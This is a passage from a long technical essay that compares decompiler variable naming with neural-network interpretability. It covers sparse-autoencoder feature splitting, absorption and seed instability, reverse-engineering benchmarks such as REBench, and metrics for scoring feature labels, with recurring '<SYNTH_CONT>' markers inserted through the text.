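Programs can also keep two things in one place at once. In Hex-Rays' *Igor's Tip of the Week #155*, the decompiler wrongly combines two neighbouring 32-bit values into one 64-bit variable. The analyst can spot the error because the code reads the low and high halves separately. Each half has its own bits, so changing one doesn't affect the other. Superposed features, by contrast, share neurons, so researchers can't tell how much of neuron A's 2.4 is due to deadlines without looking at other neurons too.

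### Dictionary learning as a way of splitting

Dictionary learning uses all the neurons together. With the two directions above, the pair (2.4, 0.7) has exactly one solution, deadlines at 2 and medicines at 1.5. This is the proposed counterpart of splitting a variable, and it works in this example.

The description is no longer unique once the dictionary has more directions than there are neurons, as it must if superposition is the problem. If we add a third direction, (0.96, 0.28), for "expiry dates on medicines", it gives (2.4, 0.7) by itself at strength 2.5. The single feature and the pair both reproduce the activations exactly. But the sparsity penalty is proportional to the total strength, which is 3.5 for the pair and 2.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature whether or not the model treats expiry dates on medicines as a separate concept.

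Olah wants a definition of "feature" that distinguishes a car detector from a "car and cat detector", which seems to be an arbitrary mixture. The training objective contains no such distinction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Leask and colleagues in which many dictionary features were approximately sums of a few more basic ones, so these dictionaries had not fully decomposed the activations.

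They can also split too far. In feature splitting, a single feature that responds to all punctuation marks in a small dictionary may be replaced in a larger one by separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. The narrow labels may all be accurate, but the same paper points out that the general category may be the one that affects the model's behaviour.

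Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary that has one feature for female names and another for "Lily". Training tends to make the general feature respond to every female name except Lily.

Let $w_1$ be the direction for female names and $w_2$ a perpendicular direction for whatever is specific to "Lily", both of length 1. The activations are $w_1$ at "Mary" and $w_1 + w_2$ at "Lily". A dictionary with a separate feature for each direction uses both features at "Lily", each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. A dictionary with a feature for the combined direction, $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, uses only that feature, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty every time "Lily" appears.

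*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a range of dictionaries, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones. Researchers measured these rates against directions trained to detect each concept, so some of the apparent gaps could come from a mismatch between those directions and the model's own units.

If absorption affected feature 20817, a label such as "deadlines and expiry dates" could fit every passage the analyst has seen and still fail on passports, because another feature activates on them instead. The model would still represent the expiry date in "The passport expires in May", even with feature 20817 inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that neither splitting nor absorption justifies treating an inactive coordinate as a sign that the information is absent. A reverse engineer would find it very odd if `count`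 held the number of matches for every letter except "q", which had its own variable.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Two dictionaries can also disagree when their training differs only in the random starting values. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries this way on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features and used 64 of them per token. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

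On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but many features came back in nearly every run and a smaller group came back in almost none. A cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. That is far closer than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but not close enough to assume that one label fits both.

The unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs. To allow for this difference in activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, and still found that removing the stable ones damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the machine-written labels for unstable features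 and 11.3% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell from the label alone whether a feature was stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

The unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. The dictionaries seem to have divided that region differently, as two surveyors might map one field, one using axes that run north and east and the other using axes that run northeast and northwest. Both maps would describe every point correctly, but "distance along the first axis" would mean something different on each.

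Reproducibility may be much lower in other networks. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations and matches features across three dictionaries per network, each trained from a different seed. It reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 and interprets this as the seeds finding "different but equally valid decompositions". These networks are very different from language models, so the result is weak evidence about Gemma or Llama.

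Whether a feature has reappeared depends on whether one compares directions or activations. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that the two kinds of similarity are independent, even for dictionaries that reconstruct perfectly. Two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together.

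If feature splitting turns a general feature into four equally important narrow ones with the same direction as the original, each has a cosine of 1 with the original. But the similarity between each narrow feature's activations and the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1, is only $\sqrt{1/4}$, or 0.5. A researcher will therefore find four perfect matches for the original feature by comparing directions, but may find none by comparing activations.

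Effects on the output are a third basis for comparison. If the output responds linearly to changes in the activations, with a matrix $J$ that turns one into the other, the similarity of the two features' effects is

$$s_{\text{effect}} = \rho \cdot \cos(J d_1, J d_2)$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity of their activations and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their directions. Two features with $\rho = 0.5$ therefore can't score above 0.5 on effects. Perpendicular directions can still score highly if $J$ sends them to the same change in the output.

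Suvorikova and colleagues use fractions, rather than a yes-or-no answer, to describe how features in two dictionaries correspond. In their idealised model of absorption, if a specific feature has absorbed 20% of a general feature's activity (measured by squared activation), 80% of the general feature corresponds to the feature of the same name in the other dictionary and 20% to the specific feature. These fractions describe the relationship well, but copying the old label across would be only 80% right.

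### One label on a hundred features

Even a feature with a single clear meaning may share its label with many others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers on an earlier project had labeled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features, at 18 different places in the two models.

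McCann also calculates how far a label narrows down the choice of feature. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722$, or about 9.5 bits of information. If $n_a$ features have label $a$, the uncertainty that remains after reading the label is, on average,

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{722} \log_2 n_a \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

This is like having to choose among about seven equally likely candidates. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 bits of it, nearly a third.

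The researchers who wrote the labels evidently knew that some of these features differed. Their notes describe various "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages, and some as predicting "are" or "were". The short label omits these differences. McCann concludes that readers should take a claim about "the plural nouns feature" as a claim about one of the features with that label.

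The exact percentages probably don't apply to a whole dictionary. The ten most common labels all concern singular and plural forms and cover 38.9% of the features, so this collection was unusually focused on grammar. A random sample would be more varied. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often but didn't measure them. Explainers often write whole phrases, which would make identical wording rarer without necessarily making the meanings more distinct.

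Some shared labels are also harmless. McCann acknowledges that a model may pass the same information from layer to layer, in which case the same label could be right for features in several layers. Similarly, thousands of variables in programs are called `len`, which rarely confuses anyone because each belongs to one function, where the reader can see what it measures. Two library functions that FLIRT can't tell apart contain the same code. Nothing guarantees that the 101 features do the same thing, and a reader who sees only the label can't tell which of them do.

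### Whether the split has to be unique

Defenders of dictionary learning can reply that a description can be useful without being the only one. The seed experiments support this to some extent, since the features that contribute most to reconstructing the activations usually reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them to initialize new dictionaries. After brief further training, these reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries.

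This is a good reply for someone who wants to steer a model or find examples of a behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can remain useful for control even when the account of its mechanism is wrong. The reply is less satisfactory for someone who wants to say what concepts the model has. If feature 20817 appears in one run and not in the next 95, its label describes that run's dictionary as much as it describes the model, and even a feature that does reappear can have a false label.

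The other reply is that reverse engineers manage perfectly well without recovering a unique list of variables. Hex-Rays' *Igor’s tip of the week #77* shows a driver in which the compiler copied a value called `DeviceObject` from the stack into a register. The decompiler listed the copy as a second variable, `v6`, because it couldn't rule out that other writes had changed the original. The analyst merged the two by hand, again without any check from the tool. Another decompiler or analyst might have produced a different list, and neither list would necessarily match the source.

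This is true, so a label can be useful even if its feature is not the only possible one. But different decompilations of `sub_401250` are much easier to reconcile than different dictionaries. Each variable in either listing is a group of single-assignment values, so an analyst can record which values each group contains and translate one listing into the other. Both listings, if correct, also compute the same results. Dictionaries, however, leave some of the activations unexplained, and two dictionaries may leave out different parts.

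Single assignment also limits how far splitting can go, because a function has only so many assignments. Nobody has found a similar limit for features. In a larger dictionary, the punctuation feature can become a comma feature, which can then split into one for commas in lists and another for commas in dates. The splitting stops only at the dictionary size the researchers chose.

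## Where the right answers come from

Researchers who test naming tools usually choose programs whose source code is public, so when two decompilers divide a function into different variables, they can look up what the programmer declared. Nobody can look up the right label for a neural network feature, so researchers who want a firm test of a labeling method have to build a case where they already know the answer.

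### Compiling a program with its answers

Researchers usually test a naming tool on paired builds like those VarBERT was trained on, one with debug information and one stripped. They run the tool on the stripped copy and compare the names it predicts with those in the original. Stripping doesn't move any code, so if the function at address 401136 is called `count_byte` in the original, that is the correct name for `sub_401136` in the stripped copy.

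Optimization can break this match. A compiler may inline `count_byte`, which means copying its body into each function that calls it, and then omit the separate version. The stripped program then has no `sub_401136`. The decompiler shows the loop from `count_byte` inside another function, so there is no separate function to give that name.

The compiler can also remove variables. The loop uses `i` only to step through the buffer, so the compiler may replace `i` with a pointer that moves along the bytes. The `i` in the answer key then matches nothing in the listing, and the programmer never named the pointer that replaced it.

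Structures cause a third mismatch. Won and colleagues give the example of a function that declares one variable, `val`, of this type:

```c
typedef struct {
    int a;
    short b;
    unsigned int c;
} data;
```

The function reads three numbers into `val` and returns their sum. When Ghidra decompiles the version without debug information, it shows three unrelated variables:

```c
int local_1c;
short local_18[2];
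int local_14;
```

The analyst sees three variables where the programmer declared one. `local_18` looks like an array of two numbers, apparently because the compiler left two unused bytes after `b` so that `c` would start at a multiple of four.

Researchers can avoid the mismatch by giving the tool decompiled code from the unstripped build with the names hidden. Won and colleagues criticize earlier work for doing this because, as in Pal and colleagues' example, the debug information also restores the structures. Other tests give the tool less extra information. According to *BLens* (2024), a naming system called DEXTER reads where each function begins and ends from the symbol table, on the grounds that finding those boundaries is a separate problem.

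### REBench's map of the stack

Won and colleagues built REBench to test models on truly stripped code and still have an answer for each variable. They compiled 96 open-source projects for four types of processor at four levels of optimization, and kept both an unstripped and a stripped version.

Their program first uses Ghidra to decompile the unstripped version. For every function, it records which variable occupies each byte of the stack and that variable's type. An `int` in bytes 0 to 3 therefore gets four identical entries. The program then decompiles the stripped version, replaces each variable with a placeholder such as `VAR1`, and uses the variable's stack position to look up the answer.

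This works even when the two listings divide the stack differently. In the example, `val` covers twelve bytes, and all three of Ghidra's variables lie inside them. The algorithm that Won and colleagues print gives `val`, with type `data`, as the right answer for each of the three. This preserves the information that they belong together, but a model that called them `a`, `b` and `c` would get no credit, even though the programmer gave the members exactly those names.

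Won and colleagues had a good reason for not using the debug information alone as the answer key. Decompilers often show more or fewer variables than the source has, so a model would lose marks for failing to name variables it was never shown. They also argue that a separate key would be redundant, since the decompiler already uses the debug information to rebuild the stack, and that it could miss the way the decompiler regroups variables. The drawback of relying on Ghidra is that its mistakes can get into the key. Won and colleagues acknowledge that Ghidra sometimes omits types or shows variables that were not in the source, such as the check values that compilers insert to detect memory errors.

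The map also seems to hold only one name per byte in each function. In `load_settings`, where `fd` and `n_bytes` share four bytes, it would keep only one of the two names. Values that stay in registers have no stack position to look up. In REBench's 64-bit Intel (x64) programs, the number of variables falls from 3.65 million without optimization to 1.65 million at the first optimization level, while the number of functions falls only from 2.87 million to 2.45 million. The counts don't show how many of the missing variables moved to registers and how many vanished.

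All these figures come from filtered data. Won and colleagues removed duplicates and very short functions, such as those with fewer than ten lines of decompiled code. This eliminated more than a third of the unoptimized x64 functions. Short functions give a model little information, but an analyst encounters them in every real program.

### How seven models did on REBench

Won and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models of 13 to 15 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025, and tested them on 40,000 functions. The table gives the best F1 score (from 0 to 1) among the seven for code compiled without optimization and at the highest optimization level. Synonyms get credit when names are scored, but types must match exactly.

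| Processor | Function names: none | highest | Variable names: none | highest | Types: none | highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x64 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.207 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| x86 (32-bit Intel) | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| ARM | 0.107 | 0.126 | 0.236 | 0.141 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| MIPS | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.079 | 0.045 | 0.022 |

In Won and colleagues' results, scores for variable names fall on optimized code for x64 and ARM, at least for the better models, but the best scores rise slightly for x86 and MIPS. These results only partly support their conclusion that all models do worse on optimized code. They do show that these models are poor at all three tasks, and worst at types.

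The models failed partly for reasons that have little to do with understanding code. They often skipped some of the names they had to supply, and some wrote such long explanations that they ran out of space before answering. Won and colleagues also left out larger commercial models, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would perform.

### One system with very different scores

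A shared test set is still useful, because published scores for the same system can differ greatly. Won and colleagues give the example of AsmDepictor, which translates a function's machine instructions into a name. Kim, Bak and colleagues (2023) introduced the system in *A Transformer-based Function Symbol Name Inference Model from an Assembly Language* and reported an F1 score of 0.715 on a collection of about 520,000 functions.

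Won and colleagues compare this figure with two others, 0.351 and 0.05, which they attribute to the evaluation of SymGen, a later system that generates function names. It is unclear from their wording which system got which score, but most likely SymGen scored 0.351 and AsmDepictor 0.05 on the same x64 functions. That gap is roughly consistent with *Beyond Classification*, in which Jiang, Jin and Lin (2025) claim F1 scores up to almost six times those of the best earlier system. If this reading is right, AsmDepictor's score was 14 times as high in its developers' own test as in a competitor's.

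The right answers in both tests could come from debug information and the results could still be this different, because they also depend on which functions are tested. Kim and colleagues worked only with x64 code and assumed heavy optimization. Overlap between training and test functions can matter even more. Jiang, Jin and Lin report that SymLM's F1 fell from over 0.73 on its own test set to 0.08 on functions absent from its training data. *BLens* adds a strict setting that also removes components shared between different projects.

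### Whether another programmer would have chosen the same name

Even a perfectly aligned answer key contains only the names that particular programmers chose. Kim and colleagues assume that function names in well-developed programs describe the code well. This is often true, but programmers also write misleading names, such as `set` for a function that returns a value. There is also usually more than one good name.

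To show how strict exact matching is, Won and colleagues cite a finding that two developers would give an identical function the same name only 6.9% of the time. The original study, *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021), measured something slightly different. It gave 234 students and professional developers descriptions of programming problems, mostly without any code, and asked them to name variables, constants, data structures and functions that a solution might use.

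If a fraction $p_i$ of the participants choose name $i$, the chance that two of them agree is

$$P = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Suppose programmers named `a2` in the same proportions as in the earlier VarBERT example, with 55% choosing `len`, 20% `size`, 13% `n` and 3% `count`. Two of them would pick the same name about 36% of the time (0.55² + 0.20² + 0.13² + 0.03²), ignoring rarer names.

The 6.9% is the median over 47 versions of the questions, and the results ranged from 2.5% to 64.6%. Agreement was highest for a data structure representing a maze, and most people who read its description in Hebrew gave it the same name. Only 11 of the 47 versions asked for a function name, and their median was lower, at about 4.6%. So Won and colleagues describe the study inaccurately, but the figure they cite doesn't exaggerate how much programmers disagree about function names.

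People rarely agree on variable names even when they can see the code, as reverse engineers can. Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, tested a task closer to reverse engineering. They replaced the variable names in working Python code with single letters and asked people to supply better ones. The median chance of agreement was 6.0%. In one of their two experiments, 45 participants saw three short functions from public libraries, each renamed `foo`, and the median for those variables was about 4.1%.

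A naming tool can score higher than these low figures because it can always pick the most popular name, which for `a2` would be right 55% of the time, not 36%. In the experiment with `foo`, the most popular name for each variable made up 7% to 41% of the answers. VarBERT's score on real code is higher, at 50.7%, perhaps because real code has many conventional names. Alpern and colleagues didn't ask for names for loop counters, which most programmers would call `i`.

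Much of the disagreement is about what to include in a name. One constant in the study held the number of points for each correct answer in a quiz. Nearly everyone used a word for points or score, but some people mentioned the question and others the answer, and only some specified that the answer had to be correct. A reader would understand either `points_per_question` or `correct_answer_score`, even though the two names share no words.

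The original name can also mislead readers, even when a tool recovers it exactly. When Feitelson and colleagues asked what `pay(hours, rate)` does, 49 people thought it calculates the amount to pay and 36 thought it transfers the money. Debug information is therefore a much better source of right answers for a variable's size and location, which the compiler set, than for its name.

### Networks with known mechanisms

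For neural networks, *Tracr* (2023) comes closest to compiling with debug information. It turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, which fills the missing row for source code in Olah's table. If a researcher uses it to compile a short program that counts the letter "a" in a word, the researcher knows which activations hold the count because the compiler put it there. If an explainer then labels that direction "fruit" because its values are high for "banana" and "papaya", the researcher can tell that the label is wrong without sampling more inputs.

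*Tracr* proposes the networks it compiles as test cases for interpretability tools in general. It provides a way to make networks with known answers, but doesn't report results for labeling methods. Its developers say that nobody is likely to compile a full language model with it.

*InterpBench* (2024) also starts from known algorithms, but trains its networks to carry them out. It contains 86 small transformers, each with one known circuit, meaning the set of parts and connections that runs the algorithm. Trained weights should look more natural than compiled ones, but the researchers must check that training produced the intended circuit. They report that an earlier version of their training method failed to produce it.

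*InterpBench* compares methods that search for circuits. One of them, ACDC, found the true circuits substantially better than two versions of Subnetwork Probing, but showed no statistically significant difference from a gradient-based method. These tests show whether a method can find the parts that matter. The methods don't describe those parts in words, so one could pick out every part of the letter-counting circuit without revealing that it counts letters.

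*FIND* (2023) tests descriptions of functions that stand alone, without a surrounding network, and whose structure FIND's developers already know. The method being tested can try inputs, such as "Japan", "Mexico" and "Peru", and must then describe what the function does. The developers can compare this description with others or use it to predict the function's outputs.

Suppose the function returns 1 for every country except Peru. A labeling agent that tries only Japan and Mexico will probably answer "countries". The researcher knows about the exception in advance and can count it as missed. With a real neuron, a researcher might never find such an exception, as nearly happened with "on Google" and "days of the week".

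*FIND* tested both agents that choose their own inputs and older methods that don't. It concluded that methods based on 2023 language models were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability tasks reliably. Current explainers may do much better, but the problem *FIND* exposed is still relevant because nearly all automatic labeling methods at some point describe a function from its inputs and outputs.

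### Whether success on test systems carries over

The case for these artificial systems is that only they let researchers be certain a label is right. Tests on a sample can miss rare exceptions, but a researcher who knows the mechanism can check the label against it directly.

*InterpBench* calls its networks a worst-case test, arguing that a method that can't find the right circuit in such a small network won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. This is plausible for methods that search for circuits, but less convincing for a method like dictionary learning, which is designed to separate many overlapping features and may have little to separate in a network that runs one algorithm. A method that passes the test may also still fail on a larger model.

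Labeling is probably easier in a compiled network than in a language model. A compiler that turns a program into a network can give each variable its own direction, so the labeler receives units that are already separated. In a language model, the labeler has to work with polysemantic neurons or with dictionary features that may be split in the wrong places. Researchers could make the test harder by squeezing a compiled network's variables into fewer dimensions, and they would still know which variables it contained. But every variable would stand for something a programmer had thought of and could name, whereas a language model may use concepts that people have no word for.

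Reverse engineers also rely on substitutes for the programs they care about. They want to name functions and variables in malware and commercial programs, but REBench excludes binaries without debug information and proprietary collections that don't allow redistribution. Its test programs therefore come from developers who were willing to publish their code. Malware also contains functions for jobs that ordinary software doesn't do.

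Even so, these stand-ins resemble their real targets much more closely than a compiled transformer resembles Gemma. Open-source programs are full-sized, people use them every day, and much malware is built with the same compilers. The source code of some malware has also leaked, so researchers can compile it with names. Jiang, Jin and Lin tested SymGen on malware, firmware and obfuscated programs, and report that it recovered names such as `get_random_ip` from malware.

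Won and colleagues also tested how well their models transfer to firmware, using 500 functions from small ARM devices. The best score for function names was 0.051 with Ghidra's output, compared with 0.107 to 0.126 on the ARM test programs. They suggest the score was lower because firmware functions have specialized names, such as `HAL_delay`, that were missing from the training data. The models transferred better on variable names, with a best score of 0.205.

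Those variable scores depended heavily on the decompiler. When Won and colleagues switched from Ghidra, which had produced the training data, to IDA, the scores of the five models that had done best on variable names fell from 0.16–0.20 to 0.01–0.03. The programs and original names were the same, and only the style of the listing had changed. A labeler tuned on compiled transformers could be just as sensitive to details of their construction, but researchers have no copy of Gemma with known feature names on which to measure the drop.

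## What the scores for names and labels measure

Even when the programmer's original names are available for comparison, a score can misjudge a tool's suggestions. A strict score counts `length` as wrong if the programmer wrote `len`, although the two names tell a reader the same thing. Neural network features have no original names to match, so researchers score a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active, and a vague label can do well on that test.

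### Marking names against the originals

Suppose a tool suggests `str`, `length` and `c` for the three arguments of `sub_401136`, which the programmer named `buf`, `len` and `target`. These names are reasonable. C programmers often use `c` for a single character, and `length` means the same as `len`. Only `str` is slightly misleading, because it implies text that ends at a zero byte, but `count_byte` reads exactly `len` bytes whatever they contain.

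The tool scores 0 out of 3 on exact match. A less strict measure splits names into word pieces at underscores and capital letters. Precision ($P$) is the share of suggested pieces that occur in the original name, and recall ($R$) is the share of original pieces that occur in the suggestion. For example, if the original is `len`, the suggestion `buf_len` has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.67. The three suggestions above still score zero, unless the scoring program treats `len` and `length` as the same word.

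Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one name into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

| Suggested | Original | Exact match | Word-piece F1 | Edit distance | Edit similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `str` | `buf` | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
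| `length` | `len` | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| `c` | `target` | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

This score measures only spelling. Compared with `len`, the useless name `pen` has a similarity of 0.67, higher than `length`, and `size` scores 0.

Embedding similarity is meant to compare the meanings of two names. A model turns each name into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If `len` were (3, 4) and `length` were (4, 3), the score would be 24/25, or 0.96. VarCLR, a model for comparing variable names, was trained on pairs in which a programmer had replaced one name with the other, so it should place `len` and `length` close together. Embeddings can wrongly give high scores to pairs such as `min` and `max`, which appear in similar code but have opposite meanings.

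None of these measures takes the code into account. If a programmer had carelessly called the running count `result`, a tool would score better with `res` than with `n_matches`. Since developers seldom choose the same name for the same thing, even a perfect tool would get a low exact-match score.

Strict measures have the advantage of rarely rewarding vague answers. The name `process_data` fits `count_byte`, but it also fits many other functions, and it scores zero on both exact match and word pieces. Strict scores can also rank tools fairly if the tools are about equally likely to choose synonyms. That assumption fails if one tool learned from code full of abbreviations and another from code that spells words out.

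### Predicting activations from a label

The oldest score for labels written by language models is the simulation score, which OpenAI used for its GPT-2 XL neurons. A judge, which is another language model, reads only the label and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

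Suppose feature 20817 has the activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 on five tokens, and a judge given the label "deadlines and expiry dates" predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both lists have a mean of 2. The numerator is 60 and the two sums in the denominator are 48 and 80, so the score is 60/√3840, or about 0.97.

The judge missed the last token, but this barely lowered the score because the activation there was weak. If the feature's weak activations all come from passages about prison sentences, a label that doesn't mention prison sentences can still score close to 1. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score either, so 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 would get the same score.

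Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly separate passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. Dictionary features are inactive almost everywhere, so predicting only whether a feature is active accounts for most of the variation in its activations. They therefore introduced two tests that need less computation. In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are on the right tokens. For feature 20817, a correct mark in the permit passage would be on "expires" rather than "permit".

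A label that gives the right words but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, especially if the words are common. Paulo and colleagues suggest using both tests to check whether the judge is right for the right reason.

They also propose a score for labels that describe a feature's effect on the output. The judge reads text the model wrote with the feature switched on and text it wrote normally, and the score is the average increase in the log probability the judge assigns to the label. If the label has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after normal text and 1 in 50 after the altered text, the increase is ln 20, or about 3. Researchers must compare features at the same strength of intervention, because a very strong intervention can make the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe. One of their features makes Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation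 but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Its detection score was 0.6, so a low detection score can mean that the label describes the feature's inputs when its effect on the output is easier to describe.

### Balanced tests and rare features

Researchers usually test a label on roughly equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, used up to 64 of each for detection. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on the two kinds:

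$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\,(R + 1 - F)$$

Here $R$ is recall, the share of activating passages that the judge picks out, and $F$ is the false alarm rate, the share of non-activating passages that it picks out.

A general label can still score well. In the same paper, one feature's label, "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers", scored 0.84 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, although most English paragraphs contain a prepositional phrase.

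A test with equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate a feature doesn't account for how rare the feature is. Suppose feature 20817 is active in one passage in 1,000, and its label has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The label's balanced accuracy is ½(0.80 + 0.99), or about 0.90. But among 100,000 ordinary passages, only 100 would activate the feature. A judge using the label would find 80 of these and wrongly pick 999 of the other 99,900. The label's precision, the share of its picks that are correct, would be 80/1,079, or about 7%.

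In general, if the feature is active in a fraction $\pi$ of passages,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Paulo and colleagues estimate that the contexts that activate a feature typically make up less than 0.01% of the total. If a feature activated on one passage in 10,000, the same label would have a precision below 1%.

Balanced tests save a lot of money. To collect 50 activating passages by random sampling, a researcher would need about 50,000 passages, and the judge would have to read them all. A small balanced test could supply $R$ and $F$ for the formula, but it measures $F$ badly. With 50 non-activating passages and a true false alarm rate of 1%, the test has a 61% chance of showing no false alarms. A label with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would usually show none either, although its precision in ordinary text would be 44%, compared with 7% for the first label.

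### Which scores notice a label that is too broad

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring measures for this kind of weakness. They illustrate it with a neuron that responds to pets and a set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" covers every picture that activates the neuron, so its recall is perfect, but half the pictures it covers don't activate the neuron. The label "dog" has perfect precision but misses the cat. In a common test, people see only the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so it can't distinguish "animal" from "pet".

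Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks that work for any measure. Both start with a neuron and the correct list of inputs that have its concept. For the missing-labels check, they removed about half of the inputs from the list at random, as if the label were too narrow. For the extra-labels check, they added random inputs until the list was about twice as long, as if the label were too broad. The measure's score should fall noticeably in both checks, which they defined as a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

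The table shows how often some of the measures fell, averaged over eight sets of units from vision and language models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Measure | Fell when the list was too short (%) | Fell when the list was too long (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
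| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| Correlation, inputs drawn at random | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Correlation, half top inputs and half random | 87.8 | 60.3 |

Only five measures passed both checks, including F1 and, when inputs are drawn at random, correlation. Most failures occurred because the neurons were rarely active. On simulated neurons active for more than a tenth of inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra labels. If feature 20817 is active in one passage in 1,000 and a perfect label for it is broadened to cover twice as many passages, the false alarm rate rises from zero to 0.1%. Balanced accuracy then falls from 1 to 0.9995, too little to count, although the label is now wrong for half the passages it covers.

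The last row of the table is close to OpenAI's original procedure. Oikarinen and colleagues think its weakness explains why the neuron labels that Huang and colleagues tested had high simulation scores but low F1 scores.

Sentences written to test a label have the opposite bias. If a language model writes examples of "deadlines" and they all activate the feature, the label may still be too narrow, because nobody has checked what else activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test used such sentences, so it could also miss such labels.

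Real labels don't become broader or narrower at random, but replacing the random additions with broader categories gave almost the same results. Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as a minimum, so a measure that passes them can still be flawed in other ways.

### Scores for networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested label scores on models that had learned nothing for a label to describe, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained dictionaries on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of those models with random weights. The first version replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix. The second kept the trained embeddings, and the third used the weights each model had before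 training.

As a control in which labels should fail, they also used the trained model but gave every token new random numbers each time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 100 features from each dictionary and took the fuzzing test.

For the largest model, the AUC for the random versions overlapped with that for the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower. A high average fuzzing score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary captures anything the model learned.

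The labels for a random network may still be true. Random weights turn the same word into similar numbers each time, so a dictionary can find a direction for "deadline" and the explainer can correctly label it "the word deadline". Similarly, an analyst could accurately name the variables in a randomly generated program. A high score is therefore not evidence that training put the feature there.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference with a simple measurement, the entropy of each feature's activations over tokens. This entropy is 0 bits if the feature is active on a single token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that the features became more abstract. It generally stayed lower in the random versions and did not rise in this way.

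Heap and colleagues don't claim that dictionaries find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one. They cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues in which label scores did differ between trained and random one-layer transformers. Their own experiments also cover only one family of models.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model and restricted the dictionary instead. They compared ordinary dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B with three restricted kinds. The first had random directions that never changed. The second started with random directions that could move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The third had a random encoder, the part that decides when each feature is active.

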